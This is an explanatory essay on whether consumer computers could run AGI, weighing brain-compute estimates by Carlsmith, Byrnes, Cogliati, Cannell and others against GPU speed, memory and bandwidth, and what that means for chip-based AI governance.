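# Could an ordinary computer run dangerous AI? Consumer hardware, estimates of the computing AGI needs, and limits on chips

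## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a program that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. The companies pursuing it build and run their strongest models in data centres full of specialised chips. Many proposals for restraining AI target those chips, because governments can count them, license their export and limit how many anyone can connect together. Some writers on AI risk think this approach overestimates the computing power an AGI would need. They believe a gaming PC, or even a home computer from the 1990s, could run one if the right software existed.

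Nobody has demonstrated that an ordinary computer could run dangerous AI, so the case for it rests on estimates, chiefly of how much computing the human brain does and how far better programs could reduce the need for hardware. People who make the claim also differ on which machine they mean, who would program it and when.

### The claims in their authors' words

The boldest versions come from Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a written conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in March 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AGI could kill everyone; Richard Ngo worked on AI governance. They were discussing whether a few great powers could control AGI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving only the algorithms, and cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold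 gain over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel processor from 1982. He added that the result might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know".

Ngo then narrowed the question to what human researchers could do in perhaps a decade. Yudkowsky answered that he would not be surprised if "human ingenuity asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995", meaning that human improvements to the software would level off at about that point. He did not know whether getting fairly close to that point would take a hundred years or a thousand.

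These are remarks typed in a chat, a minute apart, with no supporting calculation. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, later said he knew of no written justification for either.

Byrnes (2023) argued at length for a more modest claim. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, published in January 2023, he gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, will be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or better. He based both figures mainly on a comparison with the brain, introduced them with the words "I don't know", and asked readers to treat every number as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. In June 2024 he conceded two mistakes in his reasoning about memory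 but kept both percentages.

Josh Cogliati, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, agrees that current high-end personal computers, or lesser ones, can probably run AGI. He asked which computers are weak enough to be safe. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati (2023) compared the problem to criticality safety, the field that tells engineers how much uranium they can safely bring together. He proposed a similar function for computers, which would use a machine's design, speed, memory and running time to determine whether an AGI could arise on it. He could give the function's answer only for extreme cases. In a later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, he judged that 64 KiB of total storage would definitely be too little for an AGI that could gain independence, and 2 MiB very likely too little. A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB,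 so both limits are far below the memory of any current phone.

### Speed, memory and the cost of a model

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. The number of FLOP measures total work, and FLOP/s, the number of operations done each second, measures speed. Cogliati puts the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, at 25,000 FLOP/s. Byrnes puts the RTX 4090, a graphics card, at 83 trillion FLOP/s. At those speeds, the Commodore would need about 105 years to do what the graphics card does in one second.

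Such figures depend on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. A chip can do more operations per second when it uses fewer bits. Jacob Cannell, an AI writer whom Byrnes quotes, says graphics chips from about 2022 can do up to a thousand trillion operations per second, but only at low precision and only for matrix multiplication, the multiplying of large tables of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Published speeds vary a little even for the same card at the same precision. Cogliati gives 73 trillion FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, probably because he used the chip's base clock rate while Byrnes used its peak rate.

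A computer's memory size limits how much data it can hold ready for use. Cogliati gives the example of a crude molecular simulation of a cube with ten points along each edge. Each of the thousand points needs three vectors of three numbers for the beginning state and three more vectors for the end state. At four bytes a number, that comes to 72,000 bytes, more than the Commodore's 65,536.

Most of the memory a neural network uses holds its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the network has learned. Google's chatbot model LaMDA had 137 billion of them, which take up 548 GB at four bytes each. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so Cogliati calculates that a user would need 23 cards just to hold the model. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on three cards, with some loss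 of accuracy.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. It receives less attention than arithmetic speed but often matters more. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second. If a program has to read 20 GB of parameters for every word it writes, it can write at most 50 words a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. By Cannell's figures, a graphics chip can perform about a thousand low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Adding processors that work in parallel can hide latency, the wait for any one item to arrive, because some processors compute while others wait, but the total flow of data stays limited. The computer architect Hennessy (2026) makes this point on a slide about the fast memory in AI chips in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*.

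Training means producing a model, and inference means running the finished model. For present language models, training takes far more computation. One reader commenting on Byrnes's post put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Producing one word, or fragment of a word, takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion FLOP. If memory were no obstacle, an RTX 4090 running at its full 83 trillion FLOP/s would need about 115 years to train GPT-3 and about 0.004 seconds to produce a word with it.

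The table lists the machines that Cogliati discussed in 2023 and his verdict on each. The memory figure for the RTX 4090 is for the card itself.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25 thousand | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 | 160 million | 8 MiB | Probably safe from an accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's single-board computer | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | Unknown; thousands linked together are probably dangerous |
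| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 73 trillion | 24 GB | No separate verdict; close to Watson in speed |
| IBM Watson, as of 2011 | 80 trillion | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous with current or near-term methods |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 60,000 trillion | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

The RTX 4090 is nearly as fast as Watson but has about one seven-hundredth of its memory. Anyone arguing that a gaming PC could run an AGI therefore has to show that the AGI could fit in little memory as well as run on little computing power. Nvidia released a faster consumer successor to the card in January 2025.

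Yudkowsky's 1995 computer belongs near the top of the table. Cogliati takes it to be something like a 90 MHz Pentium, and he notes that desktop computers reached the Cray-1's power in the late 1990s. He nonetheless calls the Cray-1 "reasonably safe". The two views are compatible, because Cogliati is judging the risk from people who experiment without knowing how to build an AGI, while Yudkowsky was guessing at what people could do after centuries of improvement. Cogliati's evidence is that programmers have had this much computing power for decades and no AGI has appeared. That helps in judging whether someone might build one by accident, but it is little help in judging what is possible on such a computer.

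### What "enough" can mean

Byrnes states that his percentages concern running an AGI, however much computing someone else may have used to produce it. He suspects that training could need little computing too, and by 2025 he was guessing that about one consumer graphics card would be enough for both, but that is a separate claim with its own evidence. Yudkowsky's phrase about doing general intelligence "on" a 286 also reads most naturally as a claim about running. Cogliati's safety function does not separate running from training. Its inputs are an unknown program and a length of time. Because the program might learn while it runs, a machine counts as safe only if it is too weak to do either. He does separate them when he writes about current language models, which most personal computers can run but few could train.

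"Human-level" covers a wide range of ability. Byrnes's standard is John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, by which he means the ability to invent new science and technology. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast of 108 people was that an AI at parity with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration, or the speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thinks this is at least three thousand times too high, even though the Metaculus test sets a much lower standard than his.

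Byrnes expects the harder task, reaching von Neumann's level, to need the smaller computer because it would use different software. A very large language model, much like those of 2023 with some additions, might pass the Metaculus test by brute force and need a huge amount of hardware to run. He is confident that von Neumann's level requires important new ideas, and he expects a program built on them to need far less computing. If AGI instead comes from ever larger versions of existing models, his figure for the gaming PC loses most of its support. He thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is a related one, in which researchers miss a principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with scale, and still don't find it within a few years.

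Yudkowsky writes of "human-equivalent" AI on the 286, but only of "AGI" on the 1995 computer. Cogliati sometimes goes further. He thinks Watson could probably have run a superintelligent AGI and that any of the ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly could. He adds that a single RTX 4090 comes close to Watson's speed, though he concedes that memory is more of a limit.

All of the claims assume software that did not exist when they were made, but they differ greatly in how far that software was from existing programs. The claim about the 286 assumes that a superintelligence writes the program. The claim about the 1995 computer assumes a century or a millennium of human work. Byrnes's estimate is for the state of the art three years after it becomes widely known how to make an AGI that does science as well as von Neumann did. He shortens the period if the AGIs help with the work, and lengthens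 it if the knowledge stays secret and only a few people can improve on it. He gives no date for the start of those three years. Cogliati's claim assumes software closest to existing programs. In 2023 he suspected that LaMDA was already close to AGI and lacked only better training and a better design.

The speed requirement is easier to relax than the ability requirement. A system running at a fifth of human speed would need a working week to do what a person does in a day, but it would still be useful, and dangerous, for many purposes. This is why Byrnes can put a higher probability on his 2033 machine, which has ten more years of hardware progress and a lighter task. Yudkowsky specifies human speed for the 286 but no speed for the 1995 computer. Cogliati's function includes running time, but he gives no thinking speed for the PCs he considers capable.

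The claims also concern single machines, but owners can connect machines. Cogliati is unsure whether one Raspberry Pi would be dangerous, but thinks thousands of them probably would be, since together they would reach Watson's level. Because machines can be combined, he would set any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level thought to be unsafe. Byrnes cites a report that Nvidia had sold some 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently most of them to individuals. If one card can run one AGI, the number of AGIs that could run at once would equal the number of cards sold.

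### What would follow from each claim

If Yudkowsky is right about the 286, a superintelligence could write a program that runs a human-level mind on any computer still in use. This would not help human programmers, and if a superintelligence already existed, other problems would be more urgent than old processors.

Yudkowsky's guess about the 1995 computer does concern human programmers, but he allows them centuries, which makes it much less useful in practice. AGI could still need a data centre for decades. In the same conversation he accepted that governments could keep an AGI locked up through seven years of progress at the 44-fold rate, provided that they controlled all the chips for training neural networks and that nobody ran public clusters of graphics chips. The owners would also have to resist turning up the system's power, and everyone would have to know where the dangerous thresholds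 lie. He did not expect these last two conditions to hold. He worried about a change of method as large as the arrival of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which he dates to 2006. After such a change governments would have to control individual graphics chips. The pace of improvement over the next few decades therefore matters more to policy than its final limit.

Byrnes argues similarly for leaving the older machines aside. If an RTX 4090 can run an AGI, whether barely or with ample power to spare, the hardware is already in private homes, and governments could control it only by extraordinary means, such as surveillance on a totalitarian scale.

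His own claim, if true, has consequences beyond the control of chips. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have argued that building AGI sooner would be safer because there would be less hardware overhang, the stock of existing computers that new software could use at once. Byrnes replies that the overhang already exists, so hurrying would gain little. Sceptics have also argued that AGI will need impossible amounts of computing and electricity. Byrnes answers that even if he had underestimated the requirement tenfold, anyone in 2023 could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips for less than ten dollars an hour, and an AGI as capable as John von Neumann at that price would transform the economy. The hardware requirement also affects whether an AGI could keep running without people, since a robot that needs ten thousand chips to guide it is much harder to sustain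 from salvaged parts than a robot that needs one.

Byrnes's percentages concern a stage after the first AGI, when others have had time to make the method efficient. He thinks the first AGI could appear on a small machine, because far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, but his claim does not imply that it will. Nor does the claim imply that AGI is near, or that any program now available would become an AGI on a gaming PC. The percentages also do not cover how much harm one such system could do against opponents with far larger computers.

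Cogliati combines a claim about what PCs can do with a claim about what anyone can prove. The machine he is sure is dangerous is 2.4 trillion times faster than the one he is sure is safe. His upper bound also varies. In 2023 he took 20,000 trillion FLOP/s as enough to emulate a human brain, while *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* uses a figure fifty times higher. Someone who wanted to be certain of safety would have to go to the bottom of the speed range, which is how he arrives at the computers of 1985, such as the Atari 520ST with its 512 KB of memory. But being unable to prove a laptop safe is not evidence that it can run an AGI. For that claim he relies on the same kind of estimate as Byrnes, and the most developed estimates of that kind start from the brain.

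## Estimates from the human brain

The human brain is the only known system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, and it runs on about 20 watts. The amount of computing it performs is therefore enough for AGI, at least in principle. Nobody can measure that amount directly, so researchers start from things neuroscientists can count, such as cells and electrical pulses, and then judge how many arithmetic operations each is equivalent to.

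Later writers with very different views start from the same survey, Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the survey for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. He did not try to find the smallest sufficient amount, which could be much lower.

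### Counting spikes

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. The fibre branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, assumes that events inside a cell matter to thinking only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a program that reproduced the signalling could leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

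The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, far below the 100 per second that several earlier authors assumed, mainly because of the energy that firing requires. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can overstate the average rate because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells.

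The cost of each spike is harder to settle. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds a fixed amount, the strength of that synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron. That is one addition, or one FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that eight bits of precision would do. Real synapses are messier. Their effect builds up and dies away over some milliseconds, for instance, and one author he cites budgets 40 FLOP for that alone. Carlsmith therefore allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike:

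10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith separately estimates that computing whether a neuron fires, given the signals it has received, takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Over 10¹¹ neurons, that again gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of the range would be enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of a neuron's electrical behaviour that he expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary. He believes that learning probably fits within the range too, though he is less sure. The brain also has other ways of signalling, including weak electric fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells, but he judges them too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much to the total.

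The top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom, and Carlsmith does not claim that the truth must lie inside it. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also gives two examples of how little neuroscientists understand. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when he wrote nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor closely related to the one in the Commodore 64. They could observe every part of the chip and alter it at will. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

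### Retinas, heat and bandwidth

Carlsmith checked the count against three other methods, which he describes briefly in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. One is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up the computing required. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

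The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling that something expected is missing. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times his figure. The factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, ranging from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. With that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight, partly because the networks may use more computation than the retina's task requires.

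Carlsmith tried the same thing with vision. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better it performs than the network, and he calls these guesses "very made-up". Even pessimistic values gave no more than 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he takes as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

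Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This would be a strict limit on the brain only if the brain also computed by erasing bits in the same way, and nobody knows whether it does. Several experts were nevertheless confident that matching the brain requires far less computing power than this.

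The last method starts from how fast the brain can move information. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain with a data-centre chip of the time, the Nvidia V100, and thought the brain was equal or worse. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

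In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he offered 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to capture a personality. Moravec and Kurzweil used such numbers to forecast when computers would equal the brain. Many of the published estimates rely on counting spikes and synapses, so an error in that method would affect all of them, and their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

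Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. The RTX 4090 runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a twelfth of his central figure. His estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy, so he tells readers not to infer from them which actual computers could match a person.

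### From Carlsmith's range to one graphics card

Steven Byrnes makes that inference, which requires him to lower the estimate of the arithmetic and then deal with memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he goes through Carlsmith's product term by term. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses and rejects 10¹⁵, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, and he counts a single FLOP per spike. He says one published model of how a cortical neuron combines its inputs involves "just some ANDs and ORs", which are simpler than addition, though he suspects that real neurons do other things as well.

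Those choices multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives the result as 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ and uses the upper figure, which is close to the card's speed. He considers even this far more than an AGI needs, because it is roughly the computation required to imitate neurons, and an AGI would not have to imitate them. He compares this to a laptop multiplying two numbers. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them, tracking thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower.

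Byrnes would reduce his estimate by "maybe a factor of 100" because running the brain's learning method directly should take less computing than simulating the cells that carry it out. He says he is giving no justification for the number. He would reduce the estimate a little more for work that science does not need, such as processing smells. The factor of 100 alone would bring his estimate to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, at most about a hundredth of the card's speed. He leaves this factor out of his headline figure, which gives him some room for error.

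In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to write a perfect imitation of the console for PCs struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, which is a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less exact imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, usually with corrections for particular games. Another program simulates every transistor of very old games, and as of 2011 even the fastest PC could not run *Pong* on it in real time.

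These cases show convincingly that how much computing a simulation needs depends on its level of detail. They give less support for the factor of 100. Even the loose imitations needed a clock about eight times faster than the console's. To run the game with less computing than the console used, a programmer would have to rewrite it from its rules, and nobody has the rules for the brain. Jonas and Kording's failure with the 6502 suggests that those rules will be hard to work out by examining the brain's parts. Byrnes's percentages assume that someone already knows how to build an AGI, but people may learn to build one by training a huge opaque network. They could then have a working AGI without knowing which of its operations they could leave out.

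### Much higher estimates

The Metaculus forecast that Byrnes disputes comes from a question that Aguirre (2019) put to the site's users in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* Byrnes cited a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in January 2023. By about September 2024, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* had answers from 122 people and a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The spread is more informative than the median, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about eight RTX 4090s, to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, about half a million. The forecasters gave a 7.3% chance that the answer is less than 10¹² FLOP/s, which even a weak graphics card exceeds.

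Byrnes found only one specific argument for a high figure in the discussion under the question. Aguirre had written that evolution would probably have brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replied that a bare nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length just to carry a spike from one end to the other, which is not computation.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, a range they take from Carlsmith and his colleague Ajeya Cotra, and multiply it by about 100,000. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI; they entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

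A factor of 1,000 accounts for the complexity of neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict when a single cortical neuron would fire, and it needed about a thousand artificial units and hundreds of thousands of parameters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, which would be pointless if it only stored one number. The remaining factor of 100 accounts for the time between spikes. They argue that a silent neuron has still computed that it should stay silent, so they count each of the roughly 100 times a second it could fire, rather than only the spikes.

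The second adjustment is partly unfair to Carlsmith, who counts only spikes at the synapses but separately counts the ongoing computation that determines whether each neuron fires. He also addresses the objection, noting that a program that had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrived, would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each requiring some number of FLOP. He regards this as an engineering problem with present chips, which waste operations on zeros, and not as a requirement of thinking.

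Beniaguev's result is better evidence for a high figure, and Carlsmith acknowledges in his summary that it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But it measures how hard it is for one kind of network to copy one neuron's behaviour exactly, and nobody knows how much of that behaviour matters for thinking. If much of it doesn't, a computer could do the same thinking without copying it, just as a computer can multiply without simulating a calculator's transistors.

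Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% probability that an AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computing power. The low end of that range is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so their estimate leaves only a small chance that a single gaming card could run an AGI. They calculated that a system matching the brain's computing power would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on the Nvidia H100 chips of 2023.

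The table converts the main estimates into RTX 4090s at peak speed and ignores memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988, scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.12 to 1,200 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 240 |
| Metaculus median, about September 2024 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1,900 |
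| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 1.2 million to 12 million |

### How much a brain stores

The AGI would also have to fit in memory, and the obvious way to estimate the brain's storage is to count synapses. A computer engineer commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* assumed 68 billion neurons, a thousand connections per neuron and one byte per connection, which gives 68 terabytes. By his figures, 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but providing enough memory would take 960 data-centre chips, costing perhaps $50 million.

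Byrnes thinks the synapse count is misleading, and instead estimates how much the cortex stores by comparing a person with a language model. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 GB at four bytes each, and he guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that the compressed model would contain a hundred times as much grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects as any person knows. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB. Since it seems to occupy at least a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB or less. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to about 10 GB, and he thinks even that rate is rather high.

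The result implies that the brain uses a thousand synapses to store one bit. Byrnes gives two possible reasons. First, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Second, synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. One reader objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes, without proof, that a 2022 language model already contained everything that human-level language requires.

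In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10 GB figure after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte per book, that is 9 GB, though Byrnes thought efficient compression might reduce it to about 3 GB. Peek had also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Byrnes then felt comfortable only with a limit of 100 GB.

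Byrnes first concluded that memory would be no obstacle when his limit for the contents of a mind was 10 GB, which would have fitted on the 16 GB card he was assuming. His new limit of 100 GB would need five RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB each. He kept his percentages anyway, and says in his seventeenth footnote that the change "doesn't have strong downstream consequences" because he already had room to spare. That is true of bandwidth, since a card that reads 1,000 GB per second could go through 10 GB a hundred times a second, and 100 GB ten times a second if it could hold that much. But it is not true of capacity, and Byrnes never compares his new limit with the size of the card's memory.

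Byrnes's claim can still hold, but only with support from his other arguments. It concerns a gaming PC, which has main memory and a disk as well as a graphics card. Byrnes argues that most of what a person knows is inactive at any moment. Someone may not connect a painting with a drawing from his schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing, and then see the likeness at once. If an AGI's memory worked that way, the PC could keep most of it off the card and fetch pieces as they became relevant. The computer engineer suggested a similar scheme, in which the machine has many specialised networks and loads only the ones it needs, with a delay whenever it changes tasks. Such transfers are much slower than reading the card's own memory, so the scheme works only if the program seldom needs them.

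Peek may also be a poor guide to what an AGI requires. The reader who brought him up observed that he drew few connections between the things he had memorised, which made him more like a database. Inventing new technology does not require knowing thousands of books by heart, and a computer can keep the books on a disk. Savants raise the upper estimate of what a brain can hold, but they do not show that a scientist's working knowledge exceeds 24 GB.

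The other correction of June 2024 is more serious. Byrnes had confused the information a brain usefully stores with its capacity to store information. He now suggests that the brain needs a great deal of spare capacity in order to learn, because it keeps track of an enormous number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. Similarly, training a large neural network and then compressing it often produces a better small network than training a small one from the start. A program that had finished learning could do without the spare capacity, but Byrnes believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it runs, so it would need to keep some of it. In the footnote, he guesses that the unlikely hypotheses matter to fewer than 1% of spikes, and that the program could use a much smaller compressed store for the rest. The machine would then read the large store less often,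 but it would still have to keep that store somewhere, and he does not say how big it would be.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, whose figures on memory bandwidth Byrnes had quoted, accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as a good central estimate for the brain. But he denies that this means a graphics card rated at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could do the brain's work. His two reasons, given in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, both concern how graphics chips reach their rated speed.

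Such a chip reaches that speed only on dense tables of numbers, in which nearly every entry matters. The brain's wiring is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbors. Sparse wiring can be written as a dense table with a zero wherever there is no connection, but the chip then does as much work on each zero as on any other entry. Cannell estimates that the cortex is at least ten times sparser than a full table. Its 10¹⁴ synapses would become 10¹⁵ entries, and updating them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, reached the same total by arguing for 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse.

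Cannell's other reason is bandwidth. The rated speed also depends on multiplying one whole table of numbers by another, so that the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications. Running a single mind with a single train of thought means multiplying a table by one column, so the chip uses each fetched number only once. Cannell estimates about one byte of memory traffic per operation. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the machine must read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 reads 10¹². On bandwidth alone, one mind would need about 100 cards. Current language models run into the same limit when they serve one user at a time.

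A hundred cards would also be too few on Cannell's premises, because together they have only 2.4 terabytes of memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 cards. Even at one bit each, it would take over 500. If an AGI needs as many connections as the brain, a gaming PC has too little memory to run it, even before considering bandwidth.

Byrnes would say that it needs far fewer, since the information in them compresses to 100 GB or less. Cannell anticipated this objection, and argues that a circuit can be compact or quick to use, but not both. His example is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in few parameters. To find the colour of one point in the scene, the computer has to run the whole network. A search tree of the same scene uses far more memory, but the computer can find a point in it in a few steps. Cannell believes that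 the brain is a large, sparse circuit for the same reason, and that compressing it would greatly increase the computing needed to run it.

Byrnes answers by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He estimates that passing a word forwards and then backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP on something roughly comparable. GPT-3 therefore uses a tenth as much computation, although it is the more compact of the two. Cannell replies that the two passes through GPT-3 take nearer 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and that with a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thought takes only 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He concludes that the two are about equal, given the uncertainty.

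Even on Cannell's figures, the compact network does not need much extra arithmetic in the one case for which both men have numbers. He thinks it does need more training data, since GPT-3 used perhaps a hundred times as much as the language areas of the brain. If he is right, saving memory makes training more demanding, but a finished system could still be small. Keeping it small would be harder if it had to go on learning from scarce experience, as Byrnes expects a real AGI to do. GPT-3 is also much less capable than a scientist, so the comparison may be a poor guide to the abilities that matter most here.

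Byrnes also rejects the idea that a program should have one simulated connection for every synapse. If the brain represents an idea as a random scattering of active neurons, a programmer can give the idea a serial number instead. Ten neighbouring synapses may amount to one connection if they have to fire together to have any effect. The cortex groups its neurons into small columns of about a hundred, and a program might replace each column with a few lines of code that do the same job. He points out that existing programs recognise speech, classify images and control robots with a hundred to a hundred thousand times less memory than the 68 terabytes his other critic said was needed.

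Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether the size and sparseness of the brain's circuits are required by the task or result from the material the brain is made of. Cannell thinks that any system that thinks as well and learns as quickly as a person must be built in much the same way as the brain, because the trade-off between compactness and speed is a general law of computing. He cites experiments in which language models and the brain's language areas respond to text in similar ways as evidence that the two compute mostly the same thing. Byrnes thinks much of the brain's structure exists because neurons are slow and unreliable, and that a chip doesn't need it. He suspects that similar experiments would mislead people who had never thought of using one edge detector for a whole image, as engineers' image networks now do. They might compare the visual cortex with a cruder network, find many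 similarities, and wrongly conclude that the two were the same.

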